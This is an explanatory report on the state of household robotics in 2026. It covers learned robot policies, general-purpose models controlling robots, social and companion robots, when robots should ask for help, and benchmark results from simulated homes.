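| Task | Successes for π0.5, out of 20 | Successes for A²-WLA, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing back a keyboard around obstacles | 6 | 17 |
| Sorting food waste | 2 | 16 |
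| Placing a watch and earbuds to charge | 12 | 13 |
| Unpacking a parcel | 1 | 5 |
| Fetching and returning medicine | 0 | 4 |

Better prediction explains only part of the lead. A basic version of A²-WLA without future prediction already succeeded in 39.58% of attempts, and adding prediction raised that to 47.08%. This is a gain of 18 successes in 240 attempts, but if prediction had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur by chance slightly less than one time in ten. A longer visual history and better initial training accounted for the rest of the lead.

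These tests also leave out much of what makes housework hard. Each task had its own policy, trained on 200 demonstrations of that task, so the results don't show whether one policy could do all 12 tasks. The robots worked at a table and didn't have to carry anything between rooms. Correction was turned off, so the tests couldn't show how well the robots would recover from failures.

Liang and colleagues tested recovery separately, on a robot making pour-over coffee. They chose two steps that often involve a failed grasp: placing a filter on the cup and removing it. After a failed grasp, the robot returned to an earlier position and tried again. Adding a learned correction to the policy raised the number of successes in 100 attempts from 14 to 94 for placing the filter and from 8 to 82 for removing it.

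The policy alone scored low, which suggests that its retries mostly repeated the original mistake. The adapter in this test was lighter than the one in the full system. It used the current scene and up to 64 earlier states of the robot to change the next movement in response to what had failed.

Corrections this reliable would make a robot much more likely to finish a long chore. Suppose a chore has 30 steps, each step fails 10% of the time at first, and the robot can retry each step once. The robot would finish the chore in about 7% of attempts if retries work 14% of the time, and in about 83% if they work 94% of the time.

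Corrections probably wouldn't work as well throughout a household chore, because the coffee tests covered only two known steps with one kind of object. In 12 simulated chores, where many different things could go wrong, the full correction system raised the full-task success rate from 50.8% to 58.3%. The robot couldn't correct some failures, because the object had fallen out of reach or the gripper couldn't pick it up.

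Correcting each problem also takes time, up to a limit of 60 seconds. A misplaced coffee filter will stay where it is while the system works out what to do, but a glass slipping from the gripper will hit the floor before the system can respond.

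## Can a general-purpose AI model run a household robot?

The correction system from Liang and colleagues used a general-purpose AI model to work out what had gone wrong, but a learned policy still produced the movements. General-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, learn mostly from text, images and computer code. A robot can use such a model in three ways. The model can plan a chore as a list of skills for other software to carry out. It can supervise a learned policy and repair its failures, or it can choose the movements itself, without a policy trained on robot data.

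### Planning a chore as a list of skills

In 2022 Google researchers used a language model as a planner in a system called SayCan. Their robot had a fixed list of skills, such as finding a sponge or picking one up, and a way of carrying out each. To choose the next skill, SayCan multiplied two probabilities:

score = P(the skill is a sensible next step) × P(the skill would succeed now)

The language model estimated the first probability from the wording of the request. A network trained on the robot's experience estimated the second from the current camera image. Suppose someone says they have spilled a drink, and the probabilities are as follows (the numbers are made up).

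| Skill | Sensible next step | Would succeed now | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Find a sponge | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Go to the bin | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

The language model alone would send the robot to grasp a sponge that isn't there. SayCan also scored each action by how likely the robot was to succeed at it, so the robot looked for a sponge first. SayCan then added that step to the text and scored the whole list of actions again. In tests on 101 kitchen instructions, it chose a suitable sequence of actions for 84% of them and successfully carried out 74%.

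Planning has improved a lot since then, and Holson told Scientific American that "ordering the steps is the easy part". Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics family, introduced in 2025, has separate models for reasoning and movement. 未尽研究's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026), an article in the Chinese business press, describes this as applying one general model's abilities to two jobs. If someone wants their rubbish sorted by local rules, the reasoning model can look up the rules and send a VLA instructions on which bin to use for each object. The Mercedes-Benz trial divided the work in a similar way.

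Other planners combine skills from different sources. In a 2026 system described by He and colleagues, GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, chose between learned policies and a conventional motion planner. The system fully succeeded in 43.3% of 60 attempts at six simulated chores. A sensible plan can still fail in the transition from one skill to the next, for example if the robot opens a fridge but ends up standing too close to reach inside.

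A fixed list of skills can also limit a capable model. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, tested GPT-6 Astra on a real two-armed robot. Astra succeeded 25% of the time on the easier of two tests when it chose preset motions from written descriptions, but 90% of the time on the harder test when it used camera images to choose its own movements.

### Choosing the movements directly

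As recently as July 2026, Anthropic found that general-purpose models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and within weeks the model had used a cheap robot arm to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, as Williams (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*.

In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Astra more systematically on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tabletop tasks for a two-armed robot. At each turn, Astra received three camera images, the positions of both grippers and a written description of the task. It replied with a target position or angle for one or both grippers. Ordinary software calculated the joint movements and carried them out, and Astra then received new images and a measurement of how far each gripper was from its target. Astra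 had at most 100 turns per attempt.

Astra succeeded in 22.48% of 2,100 attempts, more than any of the 40 published robot policies on the RoboDojo leaderboard. The best of those, DM0.5, succeeded in 19.34% of attempts. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.88% with the same set-up as Astra. Astra's task descriptions explained how each task was scored, and the robot policies did not receive them, so the comparison with those policies is not quite even.

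Astra's average hides very large differences between tasks.

| RoboDojo task | GPT-6 Astra | Best published policy |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block into place | 60% | 0.7% |
| Arranging digits into the largest number | 60% | 4.7% |
| Sorting objects by a written instruction | 30% | 0.7% |
| Pouring liquid into a cup | 4% | 42% |
| Inserting tubes | 0% | 59.3% |
| Building a tower | 2% | 78.7% |

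Astra did well when the difficulty was understanding the task and badly when it was moving precisely. In a task based on the tile game mahjong, it could pick out the right tile but never finished, while the best policy succeeded 90% of the time. It knocked over a half-built tower while reaching for the next block. But it could also move an idle arm to give that arm's camera a better view, as its instructions recommended.

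Astra's results depend heavily on how developers connect it to the robot. A different connection, described in *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026), raised its success at stacking blocks by instruction from 40% to 100%. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a report from the Chinese AI developer SenseNova and its partners, gives a success rate of 81.9% across the whole RoboDojo benchmark. In that test, Astra could study the benchmark's demonstrations beforehand and take up to ten times the usual number of steps. The extra steps alone roughly tripled its success rate, because Astra often noticed a failed movement and tried something else.

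Demonstrations lowered Astra's success rate in one study and raised it in the other. Zhang and colleagues showed Astra one example from a different layout of the same task, and its success rate fell from 22.9% to 17.9%. SenseNova's team let Astra study a whole training set and write its own notes and programs, which raised its success rate on four humanoid tasks from 70.8% to 90.8%. One plausible explanation is that Astra copied positions from the single example, whereas the larger set showed it what stays the same between layouts. SenseNova's team also found that the benefit shrank as tasks differed more from the demonstrations, which would be a problem in homes.

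### Ten tasks for a simulated humanoid

A household robot also has to walk and use two hands. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which general-purpose models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then made ten scored attempts, each with a new room, lighting and layout.

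GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, came first with 61 successes in 100 attempts. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was second with 43. Astra succeeded in every attempt at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Few households need these three tasks, which made up 30 of its 61 successes. Every model could walk the robot to a goal.

The models did much worse at household handling. Together, they put a single dish in a dishwasher rack in only five of 90 attempts. When the task was to move laundry from a chair into a washing machine, no model finished with even one item inside. These failures are a better guide to housework than the total of 61, although the models had only five attempts to practise.

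### Astra's attempts at household chores

The BEHAVIOR Challenge tests longer chores and gives each attempt a Q-score, the share of sub-goals the robot meets. Larchenko and colleagues had a learned policy for all 100 chores but had Astra control the robot instead on 14 of the hardest.

Before the test, Astra practised each chore in the simulator. It listed the difficult parts, such as grasping a handle, and worked on them one at a time. It could save the scene, try a movement, check which sub-goals it had met, and return to the saved scene. If it kept failing, it compared its movements with human demonstrations. When a part worked, it wrote down the exact commands and measurements. The practice didn't change the model's parameters, so everything it learned was in its notes and the session record.

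During the test, Astra could no longer save and restore, and it worked from camera images, distance measurements and the robot's joint positions. It wrote short programs that sent the robot one goal at a time, such as a gripper position. A simple controller then adjusted the joints 30 times a second until the robot reached the goal or got stuck. Earlier versions had estimated positions from ordinary images and missed grasps by centimetres. In the researchers' experience, fixing tool problems like this one mattered more than the wording of the instructions.

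Astra averaged a Q-score of 0.639 on the 14 chores, compared with 0.108 for the learned policy. On installing smoke detectors, Astra scored a perfect 1.0, while the learned policy scored 0.10 and He and colleagues' world action model averaged about 0.07. The gap would be smaller on typical chores, because the team picked ones where its policy was weak and Astra had usually done better in trials. Still, Astra learned chores that the policy had not learned from 200 demonstrations of each.

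The median attempt took 38 minutes, about 17 times longer than the robot's movements would have taken in real time, and each attempt cost tens of dollars. The simulation paused while Astra was processing, but in a real kitchen the food would have kept cooking. Astra also had trouble with pouring and precise placement, and sometimes knocked objects out of position.

SenseNova's team tried Astra once on each of the 100 chores, and it fully succeeded at 37% of them. With only one run per chore, chance could shift that figure by nine or ten percentage points in either direction. He and colleagues report that preparation and one attempt took an average of more than 400 minutes and over 70 million tokens per chore, which would cost about $70 at SenseNova's rule of thumb of a dollar per million tokens. Part of that pays for studying the demonstrations, which the model would not need to repeat each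 time, but a family would be unlikely to pay even the rest for one load of washing.

### Slow responses and real contact

In a test reported by 数智前线's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026), GPT-6 Astra took 18.56 seconds to respond once, about 250 times as long as π0 takes to compute its movements. Putting a pen in a holder took Astra four hours and cost $55.

Some movements leave no time for the model to pause. When a developer had Astra control a four-legged robot's walk at 50 commands a second, the run lasted five seconds because the model could not keep up, according to 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026). The same article reports that Astra put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only two of 20. A block can be a few centimetres off and still land in the bowl, while a puzzle piece catches on the edge of the slot and needs small corrections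 during contact. Astra could make those corrections only after pausing for a new set of images.

Failed attempts also have worse consequences on real robots. Zhang and colleagues stopped their official hardware tests because Astra repeatedly commanded unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment, though nobody was hurt. SenseNova's team tried eight real robot set-ups and found that Astra could no longer raise its success rate by taking more steps, because motors have limits and objects break. It could also lose track of side effects, such as a fridge it had left open. None of these tests took place in an ordinary occupied home.

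However, newer versions are improving quickly on real robots. The robotics company XDOF ran 16 tasks 30 times each on two-armed robots. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that average success rose from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. The results also show that general-purpose models can handle some soft objects. GPT-6.2 Astra tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

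### A fast policy with a slower model

Many developers therefore combine two models. A small policy makes quick adjustments, such as tightening a grip, while a large model decides what to do next every few seconds or when something goes wrong. The large model can be slower because its decisions stay valid for longer. A decision to wash the pan before the plates still makes sense ten seconds later, but the measured position of a slipping glass is out of date within a tenth of a second. On a humanoid, an even faster controller can handle balance.

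The simplest way for the two models to exchange information is a written instruction, such as "pick up the sponge". Helix, a system from the robotics company Figure, instead passes a list of numbers from the slow model to a policy that issues 200 commands a second. The numbers can carry details that are hard to put into words, but people cannot easily read them to find out what went wrong.

In another arrangement, the policy proposes a movement and the large model approves or changes it before the robot moves. 数智前线 reports a test in which this raised success from 5.83% to 25.83% without new demonstrations or retraining. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) reports that over 50 attempts, the robot followed π0.5 for 85.6% of its steps, and Astra generated or corrected the other 14.4%. Checking every short movement uses a lot of tokens, so SenseNova's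 team had Astra review longer sequences, which gave a better balance between success and token use.

Having a general-purpose model supervise a learned policy doesn't always help. Before giving Astra full control, Larchenko and colleagues had a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, check one image a second from each of the policy's three cameras. If the robot made no progress, Sol described a way to recover, and Astra took over for up to 900 movements, or 30 seconds. The team could not attribute any gain to these interventions. On two chores that involved attaching parts, the system scored zero in all eight attempts, because after each recovery the robot went back to a policy that could not do the precise step.

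The learned correction method from Shanghai did better. It raised full-task success across the 100 BEHAVIOR chores from 40.6% to 45.4%, according to *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence*. A supervisor seems to help most when the policy has the necessary skill but applies it to the wrong object or in the wrong place.

### Does progress in general AI carry over to chores?

*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) offers some of the best evidence that improvements in general-purpose AI models carry over to robots, though its publisher, Playground, sells robot evaluations. The company combined results from many robot tests into one rating for each model. Among 21 language models, those that were better at coding usually had higher robot ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would mean an identical order). This link makes sense because models control robots partly by writing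 code. If it holds, household robots could benefit from the enormous sums that companies spend on AI for office work.

Unlike robot policies, general models also encode everyday facts and can attempt a new chore without anyone recording demonstrations of it. For example, their training covers the fact that a brisket goes in an oven and a smoke detector goes on a ceiling. This matters in homes, where nobody can list every request in advance.

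But general ability doesn't explain the latest jump. GPT-6.2 Astra's robot rating was 382 points higher than its coding scores predicted, which multiplies its odds of beating a given rival by about nine. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was far better at coding than its predecessor but gained only 70 rating points. Playground suspects that some companies now train their models specifically for robots, although it cannot confirm this from public results. If so, future progress may depend on how much robot training those companies choose to do, and models that improve at office work won't automatically improve at housework.

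The evidence that precision would hold general models back has weakened since September. On Playground's precision tasks, the leading model made no measurable progress in the year to August 2026, but its odds of success rose 21-fold in the next three months. The dishwasher and laundry results show how much the same generation of models still can't do. General progress seems to carry over well to understanding requests and noticing mistakes, but less reliably to handling objects.

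Cost may fall more slowly than failure rates. If an attempt costs C and succeeds with probability p, each success costs C/p on average, provided the robot can try again after a failure. On the hardest real-robot tasks in Playground's analysis, the best language model succeeded about one time in ten, at $115 and 30 minutes per completed task. Playground calculates that if progress since September continued for a year, the model would succeed nine times in ten, at about $12 and three minutes per completed task. A household that needed such a task done 300 times a year would still pay $3,600, so each attempt would also have to cost much less.

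One way to get demonstrations is to record the large model solving problems. Larchenko and colleagues found that they could turn nearly every failure of their policy into a recovery exercise of 15 to 30 seconds, such as regrasping a dropped object. Astra solved all the exercises they tried. They could then train a small, fast policy on recordings of its solutions, so the large model would have to solve each problem only once. The team ran out of time to test whether this training would improve the policy.

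## What can research on social robots add?

A robot that could plan and carry out any chore would still struggle with the request "put my cup back" if it didn't know which cup belonged to the speaker or where they kept it. *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain that a robot cannot reliably work out such facts from how objects look. Social robotics studies how robots and people communicate and work together through speech, gesture, expression and movement. Most factory robots need little of this interaction, because engineers specify the job in advance and fences keep people away. In a home, residents give vague orders, disagree about where things belong, and have to pass close to the robot in the kitchen.

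### Kismet and Jibo

Cynthia Breazeal helped found social robotics at MIT in the late 1990s with Kismet, a robotic head with moving eyes, ears and lips. Its expressions had a practical use. When someone leaned in too close for its cameras, the head drew back, and people tended to move to a distance where the cameras worked better.

In 2012 Breazeal founded a company to sell Jibo, a social robot for the home. Jibo was a talking tabletop machine with a round screen for a face and a swivelling body. It could chat, dance and play music, but it had no arms or wheels. Fortune (2014) reported that more than 3,500 people had pledged over $1.5 million in the first weeks of a crowdfunding campaign with a target of $100,000. The planned price was $499.

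The first Jibo robots did not reach customers until September 2017, and the price had risen to $900, according to Xconomy's *Jibo’s Last Dance, and the Social Robot’s Hope for the Afterlife*. By then Amazon's much cheaper Echo speaker could answer questions and play music. Jibo's maker spent nearly $73 million, according to The Robot Report, and laid off most of its staff in 2018. Tangermann, writing for Futurism, describes a video in which a Jibo thanks its owner and says goodbye because its servers are shutting down.

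Other social robots for the home failed at about the same time. HRI Podcast's *Why Do All Social Robots Fail In The Market* (2021) names Sony's robot dog Aibo as probably the only exception. High prices can't be the whole explanation, because the company Anki also closed, and its robot cost only $250. IEEE Spectrum's *Anki, Jibo, and Kuri*, a guest post by a former student of Breazeal, blames the robots' inability to hold people's interest. Conversations rarely got beyond one question and one answer, so owners soon tired of the robots. The post also questions the simpler explanation that nobody needed a social robot. But Jibo's owners could get most of its practical functions from a smart speaker, which suggests that its charm could not make up for how little useful work it did.

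### Learning where things belong

A robot tidying a bedroom has to know where its owner keeps shirts, but asking about every object would be tedious. *TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to infer general rules from a few examples. If someone puts a yellow shirt and white socks in a drawer, and a dark purple shirt and a black shirt in a closet, the model summarises this as "light-coloured clothes in the drawer, dark-coloured clothes in the closet". The robot then puts navy socks in the closet. The summary also gives the robot's image classifier a short list of categories to choose from, which is easier than recognising every possible garment.

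Wu and colleagues tested the method on 96 written scenarios, and it chose the right place for 91.2% of objects that were not among the examples. Accuracy fell to 78.5% when the model went straight from examples to answers without writing a summary, and to 45.6% when it had no examples of the person's preferences and had to rely on common sense.

In tests on a real robot, TidyBot put away 85.0% of 240 objects. Its overhead cameras located 92.5% of them. Of the located objects, the classifier identified 95.5% correctly, the language model chose the right place and method for all of them, and the robot completed the movement for 96.2%. These rates multiply to the overall 85%, so all the failures came from seeing or handling objects. The researchers had also made the task easier by entering the containers' positions in advance.

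TidyBot used a version of GPT-3, and its written scenarios followed neat rules that real people often don't follow. In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (Ramachandruni and Chernova, 2025), 72 people arranged household objects in places such as a fridge or a pantry. Their arrangements were looser and more varied than the kind of rules TidyBot learned. For example, one person might keep all the mugs together but not mind whether they go on the left or right shelf.

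*Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (Collin and Ayub, 2026) tests a newer system, APOLLO, on these arrangements. The system trains a small model on five of a person's past arrangements. If that model gives an object's two most likely places nearly equal probabilities, APOLLO uses a language model to choose instead. This happened for 23% of objects. APOLLO matched people's placements 61% of the time on average, compared with 44% for a variant of TidyBot that learned from one arrangement.

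These scores are probably too low, because they count only the place a person chose on that occasion, and many people would accept another. But a robot also has to recognise which objects to leave alone. When Collin and Ayub included such objects in a second test, with invented residents, APOLLO's overall accuracy fell to 39%. They have not yet tried APOLLO on a robot.

A robot can also learn what kind of help someone wants. *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) describes a system that compares the tasks a person does alone with those they hand over. If someone usually asks for help with things on the floor, "help me with the laundry" probably means picking up a fallen sock. In 29 of 30 trials with recorded videos, at least one of the system's top two suggestions suited both the person's habits and the laundry. Producing the suggestions took about a minute on average, longer than most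 people would need to pick up the sock. A faster setting took just over 20 seconds but succeeded in only 25 of 30 trials.

### When should a robot ask?

A robot that guesses wrong about a sock does little harm, but one that puts a metal bowl in a microwave can start a fire. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot should ask before acting. If someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" and there are two bowls on the counter, a language model lists possible next steps and gives each a confidence score. KnowNo keeps every step that scores at least 0.21, the threshold in this example.

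| Possible next step | Confidence | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.44 | Yes |
| Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.41 | Yes |
| Put the plastic bowl in the recycling bin | 0.08 | No |
| Put the metal bowl in the landfill bin | 0.03 | No |

Because two possible steps remain, the robot asks whether the person means the plastic bowl or the metal one. If only one remained, the robot would carry it out. A robot that always took the top-scoring step would have chosen the plastic bowl, but the scores were so close that a slightly different description of the kitchen might have changed its choice.

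The threshold comes from a statistical technique called conformal prediction. Developers collect N example situations, label the correct step in each, and record the model's confidence in that step. They then choose a tolerable error rate ε and set the threshold so that the correct step reaches it in (N + 1)(1 − ε) of the examples, rounded up. With 400 examples and an error rate of 15%, that means 341 of them. If a new situation comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in their ranking. The chance that the correct step reaches the threshold is therefore at least 341/401, or just over 85%. In general:

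P(the correct step is among those kept) ≥ 1 − ε

This is the coverage guarantee. It holds even if the model's confidence scores are poor, because a worse model simply leaves more options and triggers more questions. (Ren and colleagues use a slightly stricter threshold, so that they can be 99% sure the guarantee holds for the particular examples they collected.)

Ren and colleagues need further assumptions to turn coverage into a guarantee that the robot will finish the task. The person must answer correctly, the text given to the model must describe the objects properly, and the robot must be able to carry out the chosen step. The requirement that new situations resemble the examples is also hard to meet in a home, where a visitor or a new appliance can change what people ask for. The guarantee is an average over all situations, so a robot could meet an 85% target and still get one rare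 and dangerous kind of request wrong every time.

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a mobile robot in an office kitchen, using deliberately ambiguous requests. The robot completed 51% of tasks without help and 76% with KnowNo, which had it ask for help in 67% of trials. A simpler way of choosing which options to keep had about the same success rate but needed help in 81% of trials. Most requests in a real home would presumably be clearer, so the robot would ask less often. However, a resident who wanted 99% reliability would have to answer more questions.

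Later work addresses the assumption that the robot can carry out the action it chooses. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a system that samples several possible movements, predicts the result of each, and uses a model to compare those results with the request. If several seem acceptable, the robot asks what the person meant. If none does, it asks someone to take over and show it the movement, then learns from the correction.

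Vague requests remain hard even for robots trained to ask about them. In *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (Mi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a robot succeeded at 55% of real tasks with vague instructions, compared with 80% and 100% on two sets of tasks with clearer ones. It asked an average of only 0.55 questions per vague task, fewer than on the clearer tasks, so it may not have asked enough.

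The timing of a question matters too. Hu and colleagues had 18 people tidy objects in a simulated home while wearing smart glasses that shared their view with a robot. Eleven preferred the robot to ask about their belongings during the task, because the object was in front of them and the answer came easily. Some felt interrupted and preferred to answer afterwards. A household robot would probably need a setting for this or have to learn each resident's preference.

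### Movement that people can read

People also need information from the robot. If a robot arm and a person both reach towards two mugs, the person has to guess which one the robot will take. In 2013 Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa of Carnegie Mellon University distinguished predictable motion from legible motion, which roboticists had often treated as the same thing. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal expects, and legible if it lets an observer who doesn't know the goal work it out early.

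Their calculation treats the observer as someone weighing evidence:

P(goal | movement so far) ∝ P(movement so far | goal) × P(goal)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer assumes that the robot moves efficiently, so a movement that would be a long detour on the way to a goal is evidence against that goal. A planner can then search for a path that makes the robot's true goal seem likely to the observer as early as possible.

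Suppose two mugs stand 20 centimetres apart, and the robot's hand starts 40 centimetres in front of the midpoint between them. The observer initially considers both mugs equally likely to be the goal, and halves the odds of a mug for each centimetre of detour on the way to it. If the hand heads straight for the right-hand mug, the observer is 75% sure of the goal once the hand has moved 10 centimetres forward. If the hand swings six centimetres to the right over those 10 centimetres, the observer is 93% sure, and the whole path is only 0.7 centimetres longer.

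In 2015 Dragan and colleagues tested the idea with 18 people who worked with a robot to fill tea orders. The robot reached for a cup, and the person had to judge which one in order to fetch the right ingredients. Pairs worked together most smoothly when the robot's motion was legible. Motion planned only to reach the cup without a collision slowed the work and lowered people's opinion of the robot.

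The experiment was small, and a kitchen has many more than two possible goals. An exaggerated swing also needs space that a narrow kitchen may not have. Policies trained to copy a teleoperator aren't normally optimized for legibility, because their training rewards only similarity to the operator's movements. Still, the drawbacks of a slightly curved path are so small that developers have good reason to try it.

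### Trials of companion robots

The best evidence on how people respond to social robots over weeks or months comes from machines that do no chores. Paro, a furry robotic seal from Japan, moves and makes sounds when someone touches or talks to it. In a trial published in 2017, Wendy Moyle of Griffith University and colleagues studied 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. They assigned each home to Paro, to the same seal with its robotic functions switched off, or to usual care. Residents in the two seal groups had 15 minutes with a seal three times a week for ten weeks.

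In video recordings, residents given Paro showed more signs of pleasure and less agitation than those given usual care, but a standard agitation questionnaire showed no difference. Paro's only advantage over the switched-off seal was that residents looked at it and talked to it more. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having something soft to hold, and an ordinary soft toy costs far less than a robot.

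ElliQ, from the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, is a tabletop robot for older people living alone. It starts conversations, suggests exercises and reminds people to take their medicine. In 2022 New York State's Office for the Aging announced that it would provide ElliQ to more than 800 people. The following year the office reported a 95% reduction in loneliness and more than 30 interactions per user per day. Frequent use is good evidence that people liked the robot, but the loneliness figure is much weaker evidence that it made them less lonely. That figure relied on users' own accounts and had no comparison group, and people who agree to live with a talking robot are probably more open to one than most.

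Language models have since removed one of the main weaknesses of Jibo's generation. Older robots matched what someone said to a list of prepared replies, whereas a language model can follow a conversation over many turns and refer back to earlier ones. Intuition Robotics added a language model to ElliQ in 2024. In the same year, Callie Kim, Christine Lee and Bilge Mutlu of the University of Wisconsin–Madison compared robot, voice and text versions of a language model in a study of 32 people. The robot was good at building a connection and talking through choices, but people expected more expressive gestures from it, and it made some of them anxious. Jibo's problem was keeping owners interested for years, and a short study cannot show whether better conversation would solve that.

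Companies are still developing robots for companionship. China Daily's *Robotics companies eye homes as potential market* (2026) describes the Q1 from Qiyuan Robotics, an 88-centimetre robot that its maker offers for companionship and entertainment rather than as a full-sized humanoid that does everything. Its weight of only 15 kilograms may make it safer around children, but also makes it poorly suited to chores such as lifting a full laundry basket.

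### Does social skill make a robot more capable?

Social skill does not make a robot better at handling objects. In Ren and colleagues' kitchen test, the robot chose the right step in 87% of trials with human help but finished only 76% of tasks. It failed at about one in eight of the tasks where it had chosen correctly, and asking the owner more questions would not have prevented those failures. TidyBot's results support the same conclusion, since its failures with objects came only from its cameras, classifier and gripper.

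But many failures do come from missing information, and supplying it can bring a large gain. The rise from 51% to 76% in the kitchen test required no improvement in the robot's hands. Even a more powerful language model would have needed answers to some of those questions, because general knowledge doesn't include which mug someone uses for coffee.

By correcting a robot, people can give it information they didn't think to give in advance. In *Pack It My Way*, Kotapati, Gao and Lin (2026) had 12 people correct a robot arm as it packed a box, either through a remote expert who steered the arm or by speaking to software that understood a limited set of phrases, such as "3 cm from the fragile object". The robot stored each correction as a relationship between objects, so it could apply the preference after the other objects had moved. The software matched the expert for two of the three kinds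 of preference tested, although participants more often considered the expert reliable. If that result holds in homes, owners could correct where a robot puts things without a specialist on call. Teaching it a new movement would still take demonstrations or practice.

People's acceptance of a robot is harder to measure. They are less likely to stop using a robot that signals where it is going and asks questions at convenient moments, and a robot that stays in use can collect more corrections. Jibo shows the limit of this argument, because people were fond of it but did not provide enough business to keep it going. Social skills seem most valuable in a robot that can already do some useful work.

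### Misplaced trust and attachment

People can also trust a robot too much. In 2015 Maha Salem and colleagues at the University of Hertfordshire invited 40 people to a house with a companion robot, which malfunctioned in front of half of them. Those people rated it less trustworthy, but they were about as willing as the others to follow its odd requests, such as throwing away unopened letters or pouring orange juice on a plant. A year later, Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech staged a fire emergency with a robot guide. All 26 participants followed it, although half had just watched it navigate badly.

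Researchers supervised both experiments, so participants may have assumed that nothing could go badly wrong. Even so, the results suggest that people don't reliably adjust their behaviour to how well a robot has performed. Fluent conversation could make this worse if owners take it as a sign of physical skill. A robot that asks sensible questions about a pan of hot oil may still be unable to carry it safely, and KnowNo's guarantee covers only the choice of what to do.

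Attachment carries different risks. WHYY's *Be wary of robot emotions; ‘simulated love is never love’* says that many people feel sad when a robot "dies" and calls this potentially worrying. As Jibo's closure approached, an owner's eight-year-old granddaughter wrote the robot a letter. *Goodnight, Sweet Bot* quotes it from a report in The Verge: "I will always love you. Thank you for being my friend."

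Such feelings may comfort a lonely person, and they may make a family more patient with a slow robot. They also give a company influence over its customers, who might keep paying for a subscription because they can't bear to switch the robot off. Relatives might visit an older person less often if a robot seems to be keeping that person company, and researchers who only count daily interactions would miss this.

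Designers can reduce some of this harm by having a robot state plainly what it can't do and by letting it keep working without the company's servers. Before Jibo's maker closed, it licensed the software to MIT so that Breazeal's researchers could keep using the robots, but Xconomy reports that the licence covered only educational projects. A household robot that depended on its maker as Jibo did could suddenly stop working and lose everything its owners had taught it about their home.

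## How much household work can robots finish now?

A robot that loads nine of ten plates into a dishwasher has done most of the work, but its owner still has to check the machine and load the tenth. Estimates of what robots can do therefore depend heavily on whether a test counts finished chores or finished steps. They also depend on where the test took place, and the largest set of results comes from simulated robots in simulated homes.

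### Chores in simulated homes

BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark from Stanford University, simulates 1,000 everyday activities, chosen after a survey asked people what they would want robots to do. A contest called the BEHAVIOR Challenge used 50 of these activities in 2025 and 100 in 2026. The simulated robot has a wheeled base, a bending torso and two arms with simple grippers. Entrants in 2026 received 20,000 human demonstrations, totaling about 1,950 hours.

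Each chore has a list of goal conditions that software can check, such as a jar being inside a cabinet or a fridge being closed. The full-task success rate counts only attempts that meet every condition, while the Q-score gives partial credit for the share met. If a goal allows several end states, the software scores the robot against the one it came closest to. The BEHAVIOR Challenge ranks teams by Q-score, which its organisers say in *Challenge Leaderboard* compares policies more reliably than a success rate. A robot that nearly finishes every chore and one that never moves would both have a success rate of zero.

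An owner would care more about finished chores, and the two measures can differ widely. The table shows averages over 30 attempts at each chore by the system that He and colleagues entered in 2026.

| Simulated chore | Full-task success rate | Q-score |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up trash | 100% | 1.00 |
| Putting dishes away after cleaning | 87% | 0.94 |
| Cooking hot dogs | 87% | 0.90 |
| Tidying a bedroom | 57% | 0.78 |
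| Setting the table | 23% | 0.67 |
| Cooking bacon | 17% | 0.45 |
| Sorting vegetables | 3% | 0.71 |
| Picking up toys | 0% | 0.45 |

When sorting vegetables, the robot met 71% of the conditions on average but finished the chore only once in 30 attempts. Its owner would have less sorting to do but would still need to do some of it almost every time.

### The 2025 result

Robot Learning Collective, the independent team that won in 2025, completed 62 of its 500 attempts (12.4%) on the private test and had a Q-score of 0.260. The test had ten versions of each of the 50 chores, with the robot and objects starting in different places.

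Stanford's AI Index 2026, an annual report on AI, described this result as success on 12% of "real household tasks". The chores are ones that people do, but the robot, houses and dishes were simulated. The 12% is a share of attempts, so it does not mean that the robot could reliably do 12% of the chores.

The simulator leaves out much of what makes housework hard. Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* that it treats most objects as rigid, which limits what it can test about soft objects, food and friction. The policies had also trained on demonstrations from the same simulated houses, so the result is weak evidence of how they would perform in unfamiliar homes.

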